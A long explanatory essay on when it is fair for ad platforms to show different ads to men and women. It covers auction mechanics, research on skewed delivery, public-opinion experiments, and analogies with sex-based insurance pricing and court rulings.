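# When is it fair to show different ads to men and women?

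## How an online ad comes to be shown to a man or a woman

Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and Google sell advertising space one viewing at a time, choosing an ad separately for each person. As a result, the same ad often reaches many more men than women, or the reverse, even when the advertiser asked to reach both. Researchers, regulators and the platforms disagree about when such a difference is fair.

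Suppose a shop pays to advertise maternity clothes to all adults in one country, and nearly everyone who sees the ad is a woman. An engineering firm pays to advertise job openings to the same adults, and most of the people who see that ad are men. Many more people would complain about the job ad than about the clothing ad, although the same software, following the same rules, may have produced both results. What makes one acceptable and the other not might be the thing on offer, the reason for the imbalance, or what would be lost by correcting it. Choosing between those answers takes some knowledge of how a platform picks an ad.

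### From the advertiser's order to the screen

*Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), an experimental study of Facebook's ad system, lists what an advertiser must first supply: the ad, with its text, image and link; the audience, meaning the people who may see it; and a bidding strategy. The advertiser also picks a goal, such as showings, clicks or sales. Many advertisers set a daily budget rather than a price per click, and the platform bids on their behalf.

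The rest happens while a page loads. When a person scrolls towards an empty ad slot, the platform gathers the ads whose audience includes that person and runs an auction among them. The highest bid does not automatically win. According to Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a paper from the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, the winner is the ad with the highest "total value", which comes to roughly this:

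score ≈ bid × predicted response rate, adjusted for ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser is willing to pay for the action it wants. The predicted response rate is the platform's estimate of how likely this person is to take that action. Meta's models base this estimate on past behavior, such as the ads a person has clicked and the apps they have installed. The quality adjustment uses feedback from people who saw or hid the ad, and it penalizes things like sensational wording.

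The formula can lead to men and women seeing different ads. In an example with invented numbers, the engineering firm bids $1.00 a click for everyone, and quality doesn't affect the result.

| Person loading the page | Firm's bid per click | Predicted click rate | Firm's score | Best rival's score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man | $1.00 | 2% | 2.0 cents | 1.5 cents | The firm |
| A woman whom rivals value more | $1.00 | 2% | 2.0 cents | 3.0 cents | A rival |
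| A woman with a lower predicted click rate | $1.00 | 1% | 1.0 cent | 1.5 cents | A rival |

The firm loses the auctions for both women, but for different reasons. In the middle row, another advertiser, such as a clothing shop, is willing to pay more for the woman's attention. In the bottom row, the firm faces no more competition than it did for the man, but the platform expects the woman to be less interested in the job. The firm would have had to bid more than $1.50 a click to show its ad to either woman. The two cases look the same to the firm, which is a large part of why people still argue about the cause of these gaps.

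The winner usually pays less than it bid. On Google's search pages, an advertiser pays only what it needed to beat the ad ranked just below, or to meet a minimum if there is no such ad, as Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)* explains. Under that rule, the firm in the table would pay 75 cents for the man's click, because 75 cents at a 2% click rate matches the rival's 1.5 cents. When *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) compared the main systems, Facebook used a different design, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, in which the winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because of its presence. With a single slot, the two rules give the same price. Under either rule, rivals set the price, so an advertiser that bids the same for everyone faces different prices for different people.

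Google ranks search ads in a similar way to Meta, but uses more factors. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six: the bid, the quality of the ad and the page it links to, minimum thresholds, the closeness of the competition, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Sex is not on the list, but the context of the search includes "other user signals and attributes", which could include sex.

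Real auctions are more complicated than the table shows. Ali and colleagues point out that platforms spread an advertiser's budget over the day and avoid showing one person the same advertiser's ads in quick succession, so an ad with the top score can still miss a slot. Platforms document these adjustments poorly, so outsiders mostly have to infer them from results.

### Targeting and delivery

In *targeting*, the advertiser chooses who may see an ad, for example adults in one country. The platform then uses an auction and predictions to choose who within that audience does see it, which is called *delivery*.

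An advertiser can create an imbalance by choosing to target only one sex. Google gives the example of a fitness studio for women that does not want to pay for male viewers. An advertiser can also create an imbalance without using the gender setting, as when an employer targets a list of past applicants who are mostly men. Meta does not let advertisers target housing, employment or credit ads by gender in the United States, Canada or the EU. It has also withdrawn the tool that let these advertisers find new people resembling a customer list.

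Even when an advertiser's targeting is neutral, delivery can produce a large gender imbalance. Ali and colleagues ran several job ads on Facebook with identical audience settings. Their ads for lumber industry jobs reached an audience that was 90% male in the most extreme case, and their ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. These were a handful of the researchers' own ads, so the figures are weak evidence about job ads in general. Lambrecht and Tucker (2021), in *Algorithm-Based Advertising*, report a milder case, in which an ad about science and engineering careers reached 20% more men than women.

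An *impression* is one showing of an ad, and *reach* is the number of different people who see the ad. The *click rate* is clicks divided by impressions. A *gender gap in delivery* is a difference between the share of men and the share of women in the chosen audience who see the ad.

Suppose the audience holds 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the ad reaches 300 of the men and 200 of the women. It has reached 30% of the men and 20% of the women, a gap of ten percentage points. Ali and colleagues would report the same result as an audience 60% male, since they divide the number of men reached by the total number of people reached. Now suppose the men saw the ad 600 times and clicked 12 times, while the women saw it 300 times and clicked 9 times. The click rate is then 2% for men and 3% for women, even though the ad reached fewer women. Low reach among women therefore doesn't prove that women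 weren't interested.

The definition does not account for a lopsided choice of audience, which fair delivery cannot correct. If the employer with the list of past applicants targets an audience that is 80% male, and the platform delivers the ad to an audience that is 80% male, the gender gap in delivery is zero. But most women still never see the job. The choice of audience and the delivery can each be unfair even when the other is fair.

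### How a platform knows who is a man and who is a woman

Facebook users state their own gender. Ali and colleagues describe the options as female, male and a custom entry. They found that at most 1% of the people their ads reached were reported as "uncategorized". Outside researchers can measure these gaps because Facebook gives advertisers a breakdown of results by gender. It gives no breakdown by race.

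Google relies more on guesswork. People can open an account without stating a gender, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads demographics*. If they don't state one, or aren't signed in, Google either infers it from their online activity or files them under "Unknown". Google's *About demographic targeting* gives the example of Sarah, who gardens as a hobby. Many of the gardening sites she visits have mostly female readers, so Google may put her browser in the "female" category and show her ads meant for women. That guess is right for Sarah, but Google could easily put a man who reads the same sites in the same category.

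Such errors matter less than they might seem to, because men and women can be shown different ads even if the platform does not know anyone's gender. The prediction in the auction is based on what people have clicked, visited and installed, and men and women differ in those habits on average. Meta has been removing features that identify sex and other protected characteristics from the models that deliver housing, job and credit ads in the United States and Canada. In the same paper, Meta acknowledges that competition among advertisers, or differences in people's interests, could still skew who sees these ads. In its example, women with fewer role models in physics may show less interest in physics careers, click less on ads for them, and so see fewer. Even a perfectly accurate prediction could therefore perpetuate an existing inequality.

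### Automated audiences in 2026

The line between targeting and delivery was clearer a few years ago. If an advertiser chose men aged 25 to 44, the ad went to that group, according to Jon Loomer's *2. Age and Gender*, a guide for people who buy ads on Meta. Under Meta's current default settings, the same choice is only a suggestion, which the company may ignore if it expects better results from showing the ad to other people. The advertiser can still make the choice binding, but has to look for the option.

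The change belongs to a suite of tools called Advantage+. In *Explaining Advantage+*, Rijo (2026) says that the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some text and images, and Meta's system determines who sees which version, where and at what price. Meta's documentation for the audience tool, *Advantage+ audience*, was updated in June 2026. It lists the limits that the system will not cross, which include location, minimum age, language and any customer lists the advertiser has excluded, but not gender.

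Meta's *marketing api changes to advantage plus audience behaviors* (2025) announced that the automated audience would become the default for new orders that advertisers place through software and that leave settings such as age and gender unchanged. An order that narrows the audience now fails unless it states whether the automation should be on or off. An older kind of automation widens an audience by interests or by likeness to existing customers, but does not change gender settings. Meta's *Advantage Targeting* lists 21 campaign goals, including clicks, for which Meta turns on this expansion automatically.

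Google's documentation still describes gender as a filter that advertisers control in search, display and video campaigns. Google's more automated products are the exceptions. Search Engine Land reports that shopping campaigns allow no basic demographic targeting, and that Performance Max, which runs one campaign across all of Google's services, only recently began to allow exclusions by age.

An advertiser can also keep women in the audience but bid less for them. Meta's *Value Rules* gives the example of a business that earns more from men aged 25 to 44. It can raise its bid for them by 60% and lower its bid for women of the same age by 20%, making its bid for a man twice its bid for a woman. Meta allows increases of up to 1,000% and cuts of up to 90%. At those extremes, the bid for a man would be 110 times the bid for a woman, which would in effect exclude women. Google also lets advertisers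 raise or lower their bids for a demographic group.

Advertisers now leave so much to the platform that the goal they pick largely determines who sees an ad, as their choice of audience used to. Loomer describes asking Meta for sales leads and seeing much of the budget go to people over 65, because their leads were cheap, even though they rarely became customers. Similarly, if an employer asks for the most clicks per dollar and men's clicks are cheaper, men will see most of the ads.

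### Where the disagreement lies

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination, which US law calls disparate treatment, means treating people differently because of their sex. An employer that targets its job ad to "men only" is a clear example. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that puts one sex at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. A rule to buy the cheapest clicks could be indirect discrimination if women's clicks cost more.

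The engineering firm from the opening never asked to target men, so any wrong it did is probably indirect, and the platform may be as responsible for it as the firm. There are three main views on cases like this. The first is that unequal delivery is fair where the needs of men and women differ, as with maternity clothes. The second is that the gap in job ads is a side effect of prices, because other advertisers bid more for women, and is not a sign of bias. The third is that unequal delivery is wrong, whatever its cause, for *opportunity ads*, meaning ads for jobs, housing, credit and education, where people who don't see the ad may miss the opportunity.

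A person can consistently defend the clothes ad on grounds of need and condemn the job ad, so these views don't exclude each other. They differ on four questions. The first is whether prices, predicted clicks, or stereotypes learned by the software cause the gap. The second is which kinds of ad matter enough for a gap to count as a wrong. The third is whether an ad should reach equal shares of all men and all women, or only equal shares of the men and women who are qualified for it or need it. The fourth is how much it would cost to even out delivery, and who would pay.

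## The case for showing different ads where needs differ

The maternity shop can defend showing its ads mainly to women because men have almost no use for its clothes. Men lose little by not seeing the ad, and the slot could show them something they want instead. Making the shop reach as many men as women would probably benefit no one, because the shop would spend more of its budget on men and reach fewer pregnant women.

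Even researchers looking for discrimination in advertising accept some differences between the ads men and women see. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) used simulated browsers to test how Google's ads changed with a user's stated gender. They call it discrimination whenever belonging to a group causes a change in the ads, but add that this is not always bad, since "many would be comfortable with men and women receiving different clothing ads". They say this in passing and give no evidence for it. There is an obvious reason to show ads for maternity clothes mainly to women, but the researchers object to a gap in ads for coaching toward high-paying jobs, partly because they know of no justification for it.

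*Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) makes a similar point with two imaginary users. Bob is looking for daycare and has no interest in credit cards, while Alice wants good credit offers. A rule that gave them both the same mix of ads would help neither, because Bob would see fewer daycare ads and Alice would see fewer credit offers.

In this example, the man, Bob, is the one who wants daycare. A platform that follows Bob's own wishes will show him daycare ads, but one that goes by what the average man wants may not. The argument from need is strongest when an advertiser knows what a particular person needs, and weaker when the advertiser has to guess from the person's sex.

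### What a viewer's sex is worth to the shop

Invented numbers show how good that guess is for maternity clothes. The ad costs $5 per thousand impressions, and each sale earns the shop $10 before advertising costs, so the ad breaks even at one sale per 2,000 impressions. One man in 5,000 buys, perhaps as a present. Among women, 5% are pregnant, and 8% of those buy when they see the ad. The other 95% buy as rarely as men do.

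| Who sees the ad | Sales per 1,000 impressions | Earnings | Profit after paying $5 for the ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.2 | $2.00 | −$3.00 |
| All women | 4.19 | $41.90 | $36.90 |
| Pregnant women | 80 | $800.00 | $795.00 |
| Women who are not pregnant | 0.2 | $2.00 | −$3.00 |

If the shop knows nothing about viewers except their sex, it should advertise only to women. Splitting the same thousand impressions evenly between men and women would cut its profit from $36.90 to $16.95.

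If the shop knows who is pregnant, it has no reason to consider sex, because it loses the same $3 per thousand impressions on men as on women who are not pregnant. Sex was useful only because it ruled out men, who are almost never pregnant. Even when the shop showed its ads only to women, it paid to reach 19 who didn't need its clothes for every one who did.

The platform can do this sorting for the advertiser by predicting who will like an ad. When Ali and colleagues ran ads for bodybuilding and cosmetics with the same targeting and bidding strategy, the bodybuilding ad's viewers were 91% male and the cosmetics ad's were 5% male. Few people would complain about either result. But the gap was there from the start of delivery, before viewers had begun to react to the ads, so the platform must have been guessing who would like them.

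### Tastes, guesses and the last person chosen

Economists call this kind of guess *statistical discrimination*, which means judging a person by the average of their group because the individual facts are missing. *Economics, Fairness and Algorithmic Bias* (Cowgill and Tucker, 2019), a survey that deals mostly with hiring but applies to ads as well, distinguishes it from *taste-based discrimination*, which means favoring a group because one likes its members better, even when that means worse performance. A shop owner who hides the ad from men because he dislikes male customers is discriminating by taste. If he hides it because men rarely buy, he is discriminating statistically, as insurers do when they set premiums by sex.

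The two owners can look alike from outside. The economist Gary Becker, in work that began with his 1955 doctoral thesis, proposed an *outcome test* for bias, which compares the last person selected from each group to see whether they yield the same return. If an employer dislikes hiring women, the weakest woman it hires will tend to be better than the weakest man, because she had to meet a higher standard.

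The same test works for an ad. A shop selling camping stoves pays $5 per thousand impressions. It ranks everyone by how much it expects to earn from showing them the ad, and works down the list until expected earnings fall to $5 per thousand. This takes in 40% of men and 15% of women. The last man and the last woman it reaches are both worth $5, so the shop passes, even though its audience is mostly male. A rival thinks of camping as a male hobby and won't pay to reach a woman unless she is worth $12. The last man it reaches is worth $5 and the last woman $12, so it fails. It also misses out on profit, because it doesn't advertise to women worth between $5 and $12.

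Becker compared the last people chosen rather than the average ones because averages can differ without any bias. If more men than women are keen campers, the average man who sees the first shop's ad may be worth $15 to the shop and the average woman $9, even though the shop held both to the same standard.

A shop can use gender openly and still pass the test, because the test compares only the results. If the stove shop knows little else about a person, it may reasonably score men higher. As long as the scores are accurate and the cutoff is the same for everyone, the last man and the last woman shown the ad will still yield the same return. But leaving gender out does not guarantee a pass. Cowgill and Tucker give the example of an advertiser that targets Facebook users interested in the video game *Assassin's Creed*, and so reaches an audience that is more than 89% male. That advertiser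 fails only if women outside the audience would have responded better than the last men inside it.

The result of the test also depends on what the auditor knows. If the maternity shop and its auditor can see only sex, the shop passes easily, because a thousand impressions are worth $41.90 on average for women and $2 for men, and the cutoff is $5. An auditor who also knew who was pregnant would find the shop paying to reach women who aren't pregnant, whose impressions are worth $2 per thousand, while excluding men whose impressions are worth the same. By that reading, the shop has set a lower cutoff for women.

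A more serious limit is that someone has to decide what counts as a return. A shop counts sales, which are not the same as need. A woman with no money needs maternity clothes as much as any other pregnant woman, but the shop earns nothing by reaching her. Cowgill and Tucker mention a commercial health algorithm that produced racial disparities because it predicted the cost of people's care rather than their health. Ad systems similarly rank people by response rather than need. The difference hardly matters for maternity clothes, where response follows need closely, but it matters a good deal for other products.

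### A better signal is often a more private one

The theory of statistical discrimination gives some reason for optimism. Cowgill and Tucker argue that decision-makers who care only about results should rely less on crude stand-ins such as sex as they get better information about individuals. The maternity shop has a strong reason to use such information, because each dollar it spends advertising to pregnant women brings in about 19 times as many sales as a dollar spent advertising to women in general.

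Most people mind a company knowing that they are pregnant far more than they mind it knowing their sex. A woman who has told nobody she is pregnant may not want ads for maternity dresses to appear on a screen she shares with her family.

Experiments by Datta and colleagues show how an ad can reveal something private. They sent some simulated browsers to websites about substance abuse, then collected the ads Google showed all the browsers on a news site. Only those that had visited the substance abuse sites received ads for a rehabilitation center. Google's settings page, which was supposed to tell users what the company had inferred about them, showed no change. The researchers worried that people who shared a user's computer or looked over their shoulder could see such ads. The same test with websites about infertility, which is closer to the maternity case, found no clear effect. Software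 used to tell the two groups apart by their ads was right 57% of the time, which could easily be chance. These tests are more than ten years old, so they illustrate this kind of harm better than they describe what Google does now.

Platforms have since restricted the use of some private signals. Meta has withdrawn, for all advertisers, targeting options that refer to health causes and organizations. It has also been removing pregnancy, among other characteristics, from its delivery models for job, housing and credit ads. For other ads, Meta's position is that including gender in a model may make its predictions more accurate and give people more relevant ads. These policies favor gender, a crude signal, over pregnancy, a private one. Most women who see the maternity ad will have no use for it, but the shop doesn't have to find out who is pregnant.

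Sometimes an advertiser doesn't have to decide whether to target ads by sex. A shop can advertise to people who search for "maternity jeans" without knowing their sex or medical history, because the search already shows what they are looking for. The ad will also reach a husband who is shopping for his wife.

Relying on group averages can also harm people who have the need but don't belong to the usual group. Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, give the example of campaigns about Alzheimer's disease, which often target older people. A younger person with the early-onset form may never see them, and so may not connect the symptoms with the care available. Men with breast cancer can be missed in the same way if ads about the disease are shown only to women. Because missing an ad that would have sent someone to a doctor can do far more harm than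 missing an ad for jeans, a rule for targeting health ads can be a bad one even if it is right about almost every man.

### Whether the public agrees

*Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting* (Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on what ordinary people think. It reports 14 experiments with 9,399 participants and two Facebook tests that reached about 513,000 people. In most of the experiments, participants rated an advertising plan from 1 ("not at all fair") to 9 ("very fair").

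People consistently gave lower ratings to advertising plans that singled out a demographic group. In an experiment with 1,388 people and an unnamed product, advertising to the general public scored 5.88, advertising to one gender 4.92, and advertising to one race 3.71. Advertising to people who had bought similar products scored 5.80, about the same as advertising to everyone, so participants objected to targeting by sex or race rather than to targeting in general.

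Members of the targeted group objected too. When 495 women read about a plan to advertise a new snack in women's magazines and during women's basketball games, they rated it 6.33, compared with 7.39 for a plan that used general media. Businesspeople may react differently. Shaddy and colleagues also surveyed 164 MBA students, who did not see demographic targeting as less fair than broad advertising.

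Three experiments, two about snacks for women and one about Band-Aids for Black customers, varied the reason participants heard for the choice. Their ratings changed when the reason was a good one.

| Product, and what participants read about it | Rating if aimed at the group | Rating if aimed at everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Snack whose taste suits women | 6.41 | 7.39 |
| Snack whose nutrients suit women's biological needs | 6.97 | 6.59 |
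| Snack whose taste suits women, with no figures | 5.90 | 7.40 |
| The same snack, liked by 80% of women and 30% of men | 6.84 | 7.17 |
| Band-Aids in patterns chosen for Black customers | 6.24 | 6.99 |
| Band-Aids in darker shades that match customers' skin | 7.20 | 7.17 |

The nutrient snack is the closest match to maternity clothes, and the result supports the argument from need. In an experiment with 1,047 people, participants thought it slightly fairer to advertise the snack to women than to everyone, and the reason had a clear effect. The Band-Aid experiment also supports this argument, since the gap disappeared when the product matched people's skin, but it is weaker evidence. It had 399 participants and concerned race rather than gender, and the difference between its two versions fell just short of statistical significance.

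*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) repeated one part of this work, in a project that mainly tested whether AI models can imitate individual survey respondents. Its 357 human participants read about the snack whose taste suited women. They rated advertising it to women at 6.38 and advertising it to everyone at 7.47, almost exactly the original result. Friedman and Toubia worked on both studies, so the replication was not independent. It confirms that people object to targeting by sex, but it left out the nutrient version, so it did not test whether they make an exception for bodily needs.

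In the Facebook tests, Shaddy and colleagues measured clicks instead of opinions. They showed ads for an alcoholic seltzer to American women aged 21 to 44. Of the women who saw an ordinary version, 1.39% clicked, compared with 0.86% for a version that labeled the drink "FOR WOMEN". In a second test the difference was smaller, 0.93% against 0.74%. When the drink was a vitamin seltzer with ingredients common in women's supplements, both versions drew clicks from 0.68%. Facebook does not assign viewers to such tests at random, which makes the comparisons less reliable. And since only women saw the ads, the results show how women react to an ad that addresses them as women, but not whether anyone minds a gap in delivery between men and women.

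Participants also cared about intent. They marked a large corporation down by 1.34 points for advertising to women only, but a small local business by just 0.48. The gap shrank from 1.72 points to 0.21 when they were told that targeting by gender was standard practice because it helps ads reach interested customers. Since a common practice can still be unfair, that last result is a reason to be cautious about using opinion as a guide.

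All these experiments described a choice made by an advertiser. A gap produced by an auction may look less deliberate, and people might forgive it more easily, but Shaddy and colleagues did not test this. They also did not ask about job ads or maternity clothes. Participants generally found plans aimed at one group less fair than broad advertising, but not very unfair, since most of these plans scored above the midpoint of the scale.

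### Where advertising helped to make the demand

Maternity clothes are an easy case partly because advertising can't change who gets pregnant. Cars, construction sets and investment funds are harder cases because advertising can change who wants them. If men learned from decades of marketing that investing was for them, a platform that shows fund ads mostly to men is responding to a difference in interest that earlier ads helped create.

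Economists have studied a similar loop in hiring. In a model that Cowgill and Tucker trace to Kenneth Arrow's work in 1973, employers expect less of one group and hire fewer of its members. Members of that group then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the low expectation comes true. This can happen even if nobody dislikes the group or makes a mistake. The employers' predictions are accurate, partly because people acted on them.

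An investment firm could end up in the same position. Suppose it pays $5 per thousand impressions and earns $50 from each new account. Men open 0.2 accounts per thousand impressions, worth $10, and women open 0.08, worth $4. The firm loses $1 on every thousand impressions shown to women, so it stops buying them, and it passes Becker's test. Now suppose a year of steady advertising would raise the women's rate to 0.15, worth $7.50. The firm may still decide against it, because it would pay for the whole year while many of the women it persuaded opened accounts with competitors. If every firm reasons this way, women's interest stays low. A firm that stops advertising to women also stops learning how they would respond, so it may not notice if their interest rises.

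It is uncertain how often this happens in advertising. When Cowgill and Tucker surveyed the research in 2019, they knew of only one study that had convincingly shown a feedback loop in a prediction algorithm, and that study concerned bail decisions in Florida. Demand for a product can also differ between men and women for reasons that have little to do with marketing.

Toys add a complication because the person who sees the ad is usually a parent. A platform that shows dolls to mothers and construction sets to fathers is sorting adults by sex to sell things for children, and it has only indirect information about what those children want. A toy company could probably defend this with sales figures, and the snack experiment suggests that many people would accept them. But a figure such as 80% against 30% shows only that tastes differ, not whether the company's past advertising caused the difference.

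The content of a car ad can do harm whoever sees it. Quaresmini and colleagues cite a Volkswagen commercial for the electric e-Golf, which the British advertising regulator banned for contrasting men's and women's roles in a stereotyped way. Showing the commercial to equal numbers of men and women would not have removed the stereotype.

A preference is real even if marketing created it. A woman who finds car ads dull gains little from seeing more of them, and they take the place of ads for things she might want. Meta raises this worry about job ads, where more balanced delivery could push out openings that people would find more interesting. It also asks whether it matters if people stated their preferences or a model predicted them. It surely does, because someone who hides car ads has made a choice, while someone who is only predicted to ignore them may never have had the chance to make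 one.

For toys and cars, the loss from any one missed ad is small, and a platform can reasonably choose who sees an ad based on people's current tastes. This is harder to defend for investment funds. Women need an income in old age as much as men do, so their clicking less on ads for funds is not evidence that they need funds less.

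## Actuarial fairness in insurance, and how much carries over to ads

An investment firm that shows its ads mostly to men can defend this by saying that men open more accounts. Insurers have used the same kind of defense for much longer, to justify charging men and women different prices for the same cover. They relied on *actuarial fairness*, the principle that each person should pay in proportion to their expected cost. Someone defending unequal ad delivery can similarly argue that people should see an ad in proportion to how likely they are to respond. Courts in the United States and Europe have already had to decide whether a true average for a group justifies treating one of its members differently.

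### A premium that matches the risk

In its simplest form, the fair premium is:

premium = probability of a loss × size of the loss

Insurers then add an amount for expenses and profit. Before the EU changed its rules, the average claim by an 18-year-old driver in the UK was £4,400 for men and £2,700 for women, according to The National Law Review. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 20% of these men and 15% of these women claim in a year.

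| 18-year-old drivers | Chance of a claim | Average claim | Fair premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 20% | £4,400 | £880 |
| Women | 15% | £2,700 | £405 |

An insurer that covers 1,000 men and 1,000 women and charges everyone the same needs £642.50 per driver to cover claims. Each woman then pays £237.50 more than her expected cost, and each man £237.50 less. Some women will decide that driving isn't worth it at that price. If 400 leave, the break-even price rises to about £702, because fewer low-cost customers remain to offset the high-cost ones. That may drive out more women and push the price up again, a process economists call *adverse selection*.

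Competition has the same effect, but faster. If a rival offers women cover for £450, most of them will switch, and the first insurer will be left with men who cost £880 each. So a single price is hard to sustain unless a law binds every insurer.

The trade body for British insurers, ABI (2010), published a study by the consultancy Oxera that made this case. It called risk-based pricing "key to the efficient operation of private insurance markets" and warned that consumers would bear the costs of a ban on using gender to set prices. The argument is strongest for cover that people can do without, such as life insurance. It is weaker for car insurance, which the law requires, because a young woman can leave the pool only by giving up driving.

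The formula does not specify which group a person belongs to. A cautious 18-year-old man who drives once a week pays £880 because of what other young men do. If the insurer sorted its customers by mileage instead of sex, he would pay less, and the new premium would be just as actuarially fair.

### A true average and an individual woman

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power made female employees contribute 14.84% more to its pension plan than comparable men, because the women would live a few years longer on average and so draw more payments. In *Los Angeles Dept. of Water & Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this broke the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex.

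Nobody disputed that women live longer on average, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that "even a true generalization about the class is an insufficient reason" for disqualifying someone whom the generalization doesn't fit. Many of the department's women would die younger than the average man. They would have taken home less pay throughout their careers and received nothing in return.

The department replied that equal contributions would make men subsidize women. The Court agreed that they would to some extent, but pointed out that all insurance works this way. Healthy workers subsidize the medical care of sick ones, and unmarried workers subsidize the pensions of married ones. The Court left the fairness of subsidies between groups to Congress, which had ruled out sorting workers by sex. Actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race, and the same law forbids employers to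 use them.

Chief Justice Burger gave the actuaries' best answer in his dissent. An employer can test whether a particular woman is strong enough for heavy work, but nobody can know when she will die until long after she has paid her contributions. He argued that when individual facts are unavailable, nothing should prevent an employer from using reliable statistics, and insurers had 135 years of them. Justice Blackmun, who accepted the result, also thought it unrealistic to demand individual treatment in insurance.

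The ruling applied to employers but not to insurers. An employer could set aside equal sums for men and women and let each retiree buy the largest pension the money could buy, even though insurers would sell women a smaller one. Burger found this close to contradictory. The Court also refused to order refunds of past contributions, because sudden liability could be devastating for pension funds.

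### Europe's exception for accurate statistics

European lawmakers went further and applied the rule to insurers. Directive 2004/113, an EU law on equal treatment in goods and services, required member states to end sex-based differences in premiums and benefits for new contracts after December 21, 2007. But a state could keep "proportionate" differences if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Oxera's *Gender in insurance market* reports that every member state used this exception for life insurance and pensions, and that almost all used it for other kinds of insurance.

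The exception did not cover pregnancy and maternity. Insurers had to spread those costs over both sexes, although only women incur them. This makes it harder to defend the maternity shop by analogy with insurance, because European lawmakers barred insurers from charging for the clearest difference between men and women. The insurance rule and the shop's ads can both be fair if fairness depends on the harm done. A woman loses money if she pays more for health cover because she might become pregnant, but a man loses nothing when he isn't shown an ad for maternity jeans.

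Two Belgian men, Yann van Vugt and Charles Basselier, challenged the exception together with the consumer organization Test-Achats. *Injustice by Generalization*, a scholarly note on the case, recounts that insurers had charged the men more for life insurance than women of the same age. In *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), the European Court of Justice struck down the exception, effective December 21, 2012.

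The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, had argued that men and women with different risks are not in comparable situations, so charging them different premiums is not unequal treatment. The European Court of Justice answered that comparability depends on the purpose of the law in question. This directive made equal premiums the rule, on the assumption that men and women were comparable, and an exception without an end date could defeat that purpose. The court ruled that lawmakers who had chosen equal premiums could not permit unequal ones indefinitely, but it did not decide that using an accurate average is always wrong.

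Advocate General Kokott, the Court's adviser in the case, made the broader moral argument. In *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others*, Kokott (2010) compared sex with race, arguing that even if the risk of skin cancer varies with skin color, a health insurer should not be able to base premiums on it. Kokott also called sex a "substitute criterion". How long people live depends heavily on their work, diet, drinking and exercise, and insurers use sex partly because it is easier to record than any of these. Kokott did not think convenience was a good enough reason, and gave little weight to the possibility that some customers would pay more, since others would pay less.

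Kokott's argument is persuasive about life expectancy, but until insurers can measure the better criteria cheaply, cautious young women will pay for the crashes of reckless young men. Oxera's *Risk based pricing* recommends leaving insurers largely free to set prices and using incentives or safety nets to help people who would otherwise struggle. That would protect people from unaffordable premiums, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to being priced by sex.

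### Premiums after the ban

The price comparison site Uswitch (2013) compared car insurance quotes for more than 20,000 British drivers before and after the change. Within a month, average premiums had risen by 8% for women and fallen by 6% for men. The gap between the sexes shrank from 14% to 2%. Premiums rose most for women aged 17 and 18, by 50%.

The rise for women and the fall for men roughly offset each other, as they would if insurers had simply merged the two pools. There was no sign that the average price had jumped, but a month was too short for many women to give up driving because of higher prices. Newcastle University (2016) said there was limited evidence on the ban's effects in the UK, and noted that the Court had never told insurers to raise women's prices rather than lower men's.

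When an insurer removes sex from its pricing formula, other variables associated with sex remain. Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, used a car insurer's data to compare the usual method, in which the insurer drops gender and other variables partly stand in for it, with a benchmark that prevents this substitution. Grennan (2012), in a talk published by the Irish actuaries' society, contrasted engine power, which plainly affects the risk of a crash, with a discount for nurses, which might reflect how nurses drive or merely that most nurses are women. Meta faces the same difficulty when it removes gender from its ad delivery models but leaves in users' habits that are associated with gender.

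Equal premiums also give insurers a new reason to care who sees their ads. In the example of the 18-year-old drivers, an insurer that must charge everyone £642.50 gains £237.50 on the average woman and loses as much on the average man, so it would like to attract women and put off men. Grennan noted that publishing an ad for "cheap insurance for ladies" is an offense in Ireland, and raised the possibility of "more subtle techniques". Showing an ordinary ad only to women would be one of them. Neither the price nor the wording would look unlawful, but the insurer would avoid much of the pooling the law was meant to bring about.

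### What changes when the product is an ad

Most advertisers have far less at stake than an insurer does. At $5 per thousand impressions, each one costs half a cent, and the maternity shop lost only 0.3 cents on each man who saw its ad. A car insurer that misjudges a young man may have to pay a claim of £4,400. The shop would lose $3,000 on a million wasted impressions, but it can stop the ad when it sees the losses growing, whereas an insurer can't withdraw cover after a crash.

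Advertising also has no risk pool that can unravel as customers leave. An insurer that undercharges men has to recover the money from women, who may then leave. But showing an ad to more men gives a shop's female customers no reason to go elsewhere, unless the extra cost raises its prices. A fixed budget does reach fewer likely buyers, which hurts the shop and the buyers who would have been glad to see the ad.

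An insurer that applies actuarial fairness still offers cover to higher-risk customers, at a higher price. But a woman whom an ad platform expects to ignore an ad for an engineering job can't pay the difference to see it, and usually doesn't know it exists. She isn't shown the ad, although her expected response may be only slightly lower than a man's.

The justification for treating people differently is also weaker for ads than for insurance. In *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) distinguish risk-based pricing, which depends on what a customer is likely to cost, from value-based pricing, which depends on what a customer is willing to pay. Their example of risk-based pricing is insurance. Ad delivery is closer to value-based pricing, because platforms rank people by what their attention is worth to advertisers. A reckless driver imposes costs on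 other policyholders, whereas someone who is unlikely to click only brings in less money than another viewer might have.

Burger's argument from ignorance doesn't transfer well to ads either. A pension fund can't know in advance when a worker will die, but a platform can find out whether a woman is interested in engineering jobs by showing her a few. It also has years of data on what she has read and clicked. So it has much less need than a pension fund to use the average for her sex, though relying on more personal data brings the privacy problems that arise with pregnancy.

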